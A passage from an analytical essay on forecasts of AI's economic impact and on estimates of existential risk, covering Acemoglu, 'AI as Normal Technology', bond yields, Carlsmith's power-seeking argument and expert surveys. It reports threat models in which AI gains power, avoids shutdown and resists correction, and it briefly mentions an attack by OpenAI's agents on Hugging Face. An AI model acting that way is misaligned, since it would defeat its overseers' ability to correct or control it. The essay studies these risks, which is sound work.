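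The main disagreement is therefore about the last tasks. Automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% raises the stricter limit from 10 to 100 times, a bigger increase than all the earlier automation produced. Someone who expects capable robots soon after capable software will therefore expect a very different economy from someone who thinks people will do a tenth of the work indefinitely. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. An AI that is superhuman only at programming cannot make the whole economy boom, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

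### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, gets a far lower figure by counting only the costs AI will save on existing tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects times the average cost saving on those tasks.

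About 20% of American work, weighted by its value, consists of tasks that AI could affect. Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task, and labour is a little over half of total cost, which gives a saving of about 14%:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

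Productivity would therefore be about 0.7% higher after ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that this is the total for the decade, or about 0.07% a year, not an extra 0.7 points of growth every year. According to MIT Sloan, GDP would rise by closer to 1%. Acemoglu also gives a lower productivity estimate of under 0.55%, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and he expects smaller savings on tasks where success is hard to measure.

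By the end of 2025, people were using AI for an estimated 5.7% of work tasks, more than Acemoglu expected firms to find profitable within a decade. The comparison is rough, because using AI for a task does not guarantee a saving, and he gave more weight to valuable tasks. The evidence on savings, another of his inputs, is mixed, as METR's trials with programmers showed.

Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has partly held up. He was right that it matters whether anyone can measure success, since METR's staff found that the AI evaluations designed by models were useless. But a task's difficulty turned out to be a poorer guide to what AI can do than whether the answer can be checked. AI now solves nearly all of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, whose answers a program can check.

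Acemoglu's most questionable choice is to leave out nearly all of AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he dismisses this effect in a single sentence, although even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Research matters more than other tasks because a discovery continues to bring benefits after the researcher has finished. If METR is right, AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, but nobody has measured a similar effect across science as a whole.

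Even with more generous inputs, this method would not yield explosive growth. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, productivity would rise by about 25% in ten years, or 2.3% a year, roughly doubling a rich country's usual growth rate. But the theorem is accurate only for small changes, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when machines do nearly everything.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's ordinary technology

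In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect slow change. They argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should remain in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial.

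Their argument separates four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products. Diffusion comes last, as organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. In a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models were the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Some early adopters now make simple apps for themselves, and diffusion would mean that software is routinely tailored to each person.

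Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so faster invention does not speed up every stage equally. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and perhaps wait for a regulator. These steps take longer the more dangerous an error would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that in a world with advanced AI, people and organisations will hold most of the control, and supervising AI systems will make up a growing part of many jobs. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and think drastic measures against a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They present all this as their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

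#### Steam, electricity and computers

The technology publisher O'Reilly supports the essay with the history of electric factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new skills and managers who understood the possibilities.

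Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but the great rise in American factory productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years later. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam contributed most to British productivity growth after 1850, more than 80 years later. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years later.

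This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there will be a delay, but the delays have shortened, from about 80 years to 40 and then 25. Three cases are too few to predict the next delay with confidence. If it were half as long as the last, or about 12 years from the launch of ChatGPT, the large gains would come in the mid-2030s. AI also reaches users through computers and phones they already own, so nobody has to wire up the country first. And AI can already write some of the software a firm needs to use it, whereas an electric motor could not help to redesign the factory.

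#### Replies and later statements

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the essay's figures on adoption and argues that change could be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought. The speed at which hospitals adopt AI has little bearing on whether people could control a system more capable than they are.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027* on where the change begins. In *AI 2027*, developers build superintelligence inside a laboratory, with little need for anyone else to use it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, research depends on feedback from real use, so developers cannot get far ahead of the outside world. AI research is a difficult case for their view because AI companies use their own models. Anthropic's engineers can use a new model from the day it finishes training, without waiting for a regulator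 or rebuilding an old factory.

Some critics who expect less from AI also object to the word "normal". *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk about AI in education, contrasts the label with the title of the pair's previous book, *AI Snake Oil*. For someone who wants schools to reject AI, calling it normal may concede too much. But Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told historians in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

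Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view more than they have changed it. Interest in their essay rose after the disappointing launch of GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this strange, because one product should not alter anyone's view of AI's long-run path. By the same reasoning, they need not abandon their thesis when a model does unexpectedly well. They also doubted that there is much middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

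In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution. He argued that the view of AI as an ordinary technology is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", and he thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

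This exception makes the position easier to defend but harder to test. To show whether the framework still applies, Narayanan would need to say what measurement would count as a discontinuity. He gave his talk before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. His claim about jobs is stronger, because even a superintelligent programmer would need time to replace nurses and electricians. That claim is less reassuring about control, since a dangerous system could cause harm without employers adopting it.

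### What interest rates should reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might show what they believe about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and those who expect to be dead have even less. If enough people think either way, borrowers must offer higher rates to persuade them to lend. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the effect should reach even US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

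The standard formula is:

r = δ + θ × g + x

In the equation r = δ + θg + x, r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With δ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If people were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 8%.

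Real investors are uncertain, and this weakens the test considerably. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner if she will be hundreds of times richer by then, or dead. If she puts the combined chance of those outcomes at *p*, the bond loses roughly that fraction of its value, and over T years its yield rises by:

extra yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) / T

For a 30-year bond, a 50% chance of transformative AI adds 2.3 percentage points to the annual interest rate, but a 10% chance adds only 0.35. Low rates can therefore show that investors do not think transformative AI is likely, but not that they see no serious chance of it.

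When Chow and colleagues first presented the idea, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates are no longer low. On 23 November 2026, the real yield on inflation-protected US bonds was 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since 2002.

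Beliefs about transformative AI probably do not explain all of that one-point rise. If they did, the formula would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the chance that AI would make them vastly richer or kill them well before 2036 by about 10 percentage points. That would be a notable change of opinion, but far short of the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

### Why yields rose in 2026

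AI can push up interest rates even if nobody expects explosive economic growth, because AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Robertson (2026) reported in August, in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. The companies' borrowing shows that they expect good returns, but data centres can be profitable with economic growth far below 30% a year.

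Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes the rise in long-term yields to government deficits rather than AI investment. Yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. He argues that they should have fallen if AI investment had been driving them up. However, MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields did fall during October's sell-off in AI shares. But investors were then buying government bonds as a refuge, which lowers yields whatever they believe about long-run growth.

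Expectations about the Federal Reserve are another likely cause. In mid-November, the ten-year real yield jumped from 2.66% to 2.91% within four trading days, while expected inflation hardly changed. *US-Anleihen: Realrendite springt auf 2,91 Prozent* (2026) attributes the jump to investors preparing for higher official rates. A change in beliefs about superintelligence would be a strange explanation for that week's jump, although Lifland and colleagues published their forecasts for 2027 on 10 November.

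A better approach is to look at how bond yields move after AI news. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT examined yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the theory behind the test, investors took the releases as a sign of slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. This seems an odd response to better AI. Investors may have expected even more from the releases, or the theory may omit something important.

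One possible explanation is the kind of growth that people expect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI only made today's goods more plentiful, an extra dollar would matter less in future, so people would have less reason to save. But if AI produced a treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save hard to afford it. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs also have a reason to save more, and someone who fears extinction may still save in case everyone survives. This saving would keep rates down even if investors expected transformative AI.

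Markets may also be wrong. A trader who foresees explosive growth can bet on higher long-term rates, but she may lose money for years before others agree with her. If she foresees extinction, she can profit only if other investors come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. Well-informed traders correct prices quickly when they can make money by doing so, but they mostly can't in these cases.

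### GDP, adoption and pay in 2026

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning it would grow by 4.3% in a year at that pace (Revell, 2026, *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*). The rate was 2.1% and 2.2% in the two previous quarters (Zahn, *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*). *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. These rates are good for a rich country but not unprecedented.

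They also cannot test Acemoglu's estimate. The government revised the third-quarter figure up from 3.4% by 0.9 points, which is about 13 times the yearly gain he predicts. Economists would need years of productivity data or detailed comparisons between firms to detect AI's contribution.

Spending on AI shows up much more clearly in growth figures than anything AI produces. Investment rose by 12.7% in the third quarter, and National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes the growth almost entirely to AI. 余's *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低* cites a Barron's calculation that computers, software, data centres and research made up 37% of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. That share exaggerates AI's role, since much software and research has nothing to do with AI. GDP also counts a foreign chip as investment and then subtracts it as an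 import, so a data centre full of Taiwanese chips adds much less to American output than it costs.

In the explosive-growth models, output is invested in machines, which then produce more output. The national accounts now show the investment in this loop but not the extra output. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for only a small share of work tasks, and mostly as an aid. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, but so would anyone who thinks that AI capable of replacing workers has not arrived yet. The pattern therefore hardly favours their view over *AI 2027*.

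Data on pay are also ambiguous. National Memo reports that total US wages rose by 4.2% over the past year but by only 0.6% after inflation, more slowly than the economy grew. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output would grow faster than pay. But the Iran war set off a surge in inflation in 2026, which is a simpler explanation for one weak year.

The boom has also created bottlenecks. Builders in parts of the country cannot find enough construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. The price of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Explosive growth requires machine workers cheap enough that the economy can keep buying more of them, but for now the hardware they would run on is getting more expensive.

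## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

AI could cause a catastrophe without first transforming the economy, so modest growth figures offer little reassurance. Estimates of the risk usually concern human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Very capable AI could lead to such an outcome if systems pursued goals their developers never intended and resisted correction, if a terrorist group used AI to design a virus, or if a few people used AI to seize power permanently.

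Many AI researchers worry about misuse and concentrated power as well as about systems with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that 73% of respondents thought the risk of dangerous groups making powerful tools with AI deserves substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said this of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. But the question did not separate how likely respondents thought these outcomes were from how bad they would be. To estimate likelihood, researchers have to ask for probabilities.

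### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability. He starts from the observation that power helps with almost any goal. An AI that plans ahead and has the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gain resources, avoid being switched off and behave well until it could safely stop. Unlike a nuclear leak, a capable AI might try to defeat the people working to contain it.

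The argument covers only systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or persuasion. These systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. All the steps must happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
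| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
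| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has doubts about the second step because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without any single system that plans and understands power. On the third, he expects developers to struggle to control a system's goals, since they cannot see those goals and choose systems by how well the systems behave in training. But he thinks ordinary testing would expose many problems, and fear of lawsuits and regulation would discourage companies from releasing doubtful systems.

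For the fourth step, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, so a trillion-dollar disaster would happen only if people responded badly to them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was arguably such a warning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their work. The fifth step is a large jump from the fourth, because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The last step allows for the chance that the AI systems in charge would create a good future anyway.

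The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were less sure that AI would seek power at all. Of eleven traits that at least some leading systems might have in 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but treating the first two steps as certain would raise the product to 9.9%. Those two steps now look least doubtful, given the progress in AI agents since 2021. When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That statement sets no time limit and doesn't separate the routes to catastrophe, so it isn't a direct update of the 5%.

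### Too many steps, too few routes

Multiplying many probabilities can give too low a result. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the total. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot get more than 53% from six steps, or more than 28% from twelve, even if every step is bound to happen. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have occurred. To judge the fifth step, for example, Carlsmith has to picture a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and earlier warnings have failed. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably choose too low a number.

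Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. Raising each of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives an overall estimate of 13%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. His own low and high values gave results ranging from about 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps can hide necessary conditions. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He admits that the check is weak, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

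Eli Lifland makes a deeper objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and Lifland thinks he could equally have listed what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose safety requires developers to find a technical solution, every leading company to use it, and governments to stop thieves from stealing dangerous models. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all three is only 51%. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities therefore makes whichever outcome is broken into steps look unlikely, whether it is disaster or safety.

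A single story also leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes misuse and human seizures of power altogether, and a reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can give false reassurance by moving risk into categories that nobody has estimated. If misuse added an independent 3% and concentrated power 2%, both invented figures, the total would be:

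1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7%

Both objections suggest that 5% was too low. Carlsmith also had reasons to suspect it was too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed, and most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it. Breaking the problem into steps lets a critic say exactly which number she would change, but it does not remove these biases.

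### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having people with different views argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with roughly equal numbers of superforecasters and specialists. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, in which participants made forecasts and wrote explanations meant to improve each other's forecasts.

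Forecasters can't be paid in 2100 for having been right about extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute instead tested paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the others' forecasts. These bonuses reward careful attention to other people's reasoning, but they could also reward someone for predicting a mistake that the others share.

The table gives each group's median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report it. The intervals show uncertainty about each group's median, not about whether extinction will occur.

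| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons or disease, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The plan, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, had been to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to reach a shared answer.

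The format may be partly to blame. Participants recalled arguing through written comments, in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, and sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of its main causes. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that the answers reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is as well as beliefs about AI.

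The two groups of participants were about equally accurate on the short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their track records do not show which group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is more reliable.

### Searching for the cause of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused these changes.

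FRI considered four explanations for the gap.

- The participants might not have tried hard enough or understood each other. This is unlikely, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.
- They might have expected different things in the next few years. This explained little. One of the best questions that they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to a question of this quality to close only about 5% of the gap.
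- They might have expected different things in the long run. FRI found substantial evidence for this. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.
- They might have had different general views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The others started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

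The sceptics and the worried group barely disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would therefore do little to reduce their disagreement about catastrophe.

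The two groups' estimates were closer for the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% probability, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of harms that included a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics are therefore not confident that AI will go well, but they expect any disaster to come much later.

FRI also found that the worried group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader replied that this may come from their position rather than their temperament, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another answered that such arguments are usually wrong even when they are necessary, and that the fact that they have not persuaded good forecasters counts against them. Both points can be true. With only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed,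 the study is better evidence about why people disagree than about what most experts believe.

### What AI researchers answer

The AI Impacts surveys asked far more people. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, because fewer people gave high estimates.

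AI Impacts also asked random groups more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 2023 results vary with the wording.

| What respondents estimated | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run effect | 38% |
| Advances in AI cause extinction or disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 41% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 51% |

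Failing to control AI is only one way in which advances in AI could destroy humanity, so the last figure should not be higher than the second. The difference was more striking in 2022, when the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for all causes. Chance may explain much of this, since only about 150 people answered each question that year. People also like round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a few respondents can double the median. Describing a specific disaster can also make it easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

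The format of a question can affect estimates far more than its wording. In an FRI survey of the public, asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. People who think extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Even a factor of a thousand would be larger than the gap between those two groups in the tournament.

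Despite the 5% median, 68% of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. More than half of those asked said that other people's concerns about AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. More researchers preferred faster progress over the next five years (39%) than slower progress (35%), so those who give extinction a 5% chance do not necessarily want a pause.

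The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few campaigners. They are much weaker evidence that the risk is 5%, because most respondents had thought little about the question and the answers depend on how it is asked.

### People who work on the risk

In February 2026, organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and researchers they had invited. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The average was 34%, the middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the lowest was 5%, which was also the median in the AI Impacts surveys.

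Selection explains at least part of this difference. People who think AI poses little danger seldom make a career of preventing a catastrophe, and are less likely to be invited to such a summit. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas and had given them influential memos to read, and that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the survey records the beliefs of one professional community, and cannot show whether its members joined because the evidence is strong or came to see it as strong through belonging to the community.

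The respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which need not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still had a major influence on it, even with no present-day humans around.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but the correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in the estimates. Respondents had in mind human misuse of AI as well as AI with the wrong goals. Nearly three-quarters wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to take over, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, while respondents on average slightly favoured moving resources away from preventing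 takeovers by AI itself.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe should not guide policy, because forecasters have no set of similar past cases and no tested theory to base them on. In contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by calculating its orbit.

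The results above give this argument considerable support. Informed people differ by a factor of more than 150 after weeks of discussion, and the public's answers change a millionfold with the format. Experience will not easily show who is right either. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, that outcome will fit the tournament's superforecasters, who gave extinction a 0.38% chance, only slightly better than the AI experts, who gave it 3%:

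0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

By then, most of the century would have passed, and the evidence would have favoured the superforecasters by only 3%. Forecasters could still learn from narrower questions, such as whether AI systems start to evade shutdown, but the follow-up study found few whose answers would change many minds.

Carlsmith accepts that his numbers are unstable and that readers should hold them "very lightly". He still prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk", because two people can agree that a risk is significant when one means 1% and the other means 30%. He also argues that people who can influence the future bet on it through their actions, even if they refuse to forecast it.

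To see how, suppose that a safeguard would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe and cost $100 billion. Count the loss from a catastrophe, very conservatively, as one year of world output, or about $100 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%:

0.5 × p × $100 trillion > $100 billion

A government that understands this and still refuses to pay is betting that the chance is lower. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of the national security specialists surveyed gave at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more. The Institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* adds that 61% put the chance of catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

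Carlsmith's reply shows that policymakers cannot avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is, but it does not show that any published estimate is accurate. Judging whether the probability is above a threshold requires much less precision than estimating it. The government in the example needs to decide only whether the chance is above 0.2%. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts both put it above that level, so both groups' estimates support buying the safeguard. If the safeguard cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and the two groups' estimates would fall on opposite sides of it.

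Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of failure. This is sensible for measures that require little sacrifice, because they are worthwhile across most of the range of estimates. It does not settle whether to adopt measures that require a large sacrifice, such as a pause of several years. A pause could also create new dangers, for instance by concentrating power in the governments that enforce it, and there is no reference class of past cases for estimating those risks either.

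## Arguments from the value of the long-run future

In the example of the $100 billion safeguard, the loss from an AI catastrophe was one year of world output, which leaves out everyone who would have lived later. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent an unthinkable number of future lives.

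Applied to AI, this thought leads to a much stronger conclusion than a cost-benefit case for one safeguard:

1. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today.
2. Their lives matter as much as ours, and the value of lives adds up.
3. Extinction or lock-in could settle permanently whether that future happens and what it is like.
4. Very capable AI could cause extinction or lock-in, perhaps within decades.
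5. People alive today can improve the odds, and can tell which actions would do so.
6. People should choose what has the highest expected value, even when most of that value comes from a small chance of an enormous benefit.

Therefore, influencing the development of AI matters more than almost anything else people could do now.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known estimate of how large the future could be. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10^13 stars and that 10^10 people could live around each. That makes 10^23 people per century, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10^13 potential lives. Computers powered by the same stars could simulate about 10^38 human lives per century.

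Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, though these figures seem to suggest otherwise. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of 10 million years would waste only 1% of a billion-year future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, many authors now use Bostrom's phrase to mean the loss of the future, not its delay.

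Thorstad quotes a general claim that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend and call axiological strong longtermism. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and most of its benefits come then. "Axiological" means the claim concerns which outcomes are better, so someone could accept it and still deny that anyone has a duty to make large sacrifices.

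Holden Karnofsky argues in his "most important century" essays that transformative AI could arrive this century and lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a burst of AI-driven research could force quick decisions about new weapons, the distribution of power and the resources of space. Humanity could therefore lose much of the value of its future even if developers kept control of their systems.

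### The value of a one-in-a-million reduction

Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The expected benefit depends on who counts.

| People counted | Number | Expected lives saved or made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 × 10^9 | 8,000 |
| 10 billion people per century for a million years | 10^14 | 100 million |
| One century of people across Bostrom's supercluster | 10^23 | 10^17 |
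| One century of simulated people there | 10^38 | 10^32 |

The last three rows assume that humanity is certain to reach the large future if it avoids this one danger. But even if the chance of settling the supercluster were one in a billion, the third row would still come to 100 million lives. This is why longtermists think their conclusion holds despite a lot of doubt about the details. It also means the answer depends almost entirely on the most speculative number in the calculation.

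*Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* outlines a later paper in which Thorstad argues that leading models neglect morally relevant quantities and so greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. One such quantity is the risk from other causes. Saving humanity from AI secures little of the distant future if a pandemic is likely to destroy humanity a century later.

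### How AI could make lock-in possible

Most attempts to shape the distant future have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies ended it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain why AGI could remove the main causes of such failures. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

Regimes have fallen because outsiders invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values, or soldiers and officials refused to obey. A world government would have no outside enemies. AI systems need not age, and AI soldiers that reliably shared the regime's goals would not join a revolt. But some of these changes may matter less than they seem. One analysis that Finnveden and colleagues cite found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

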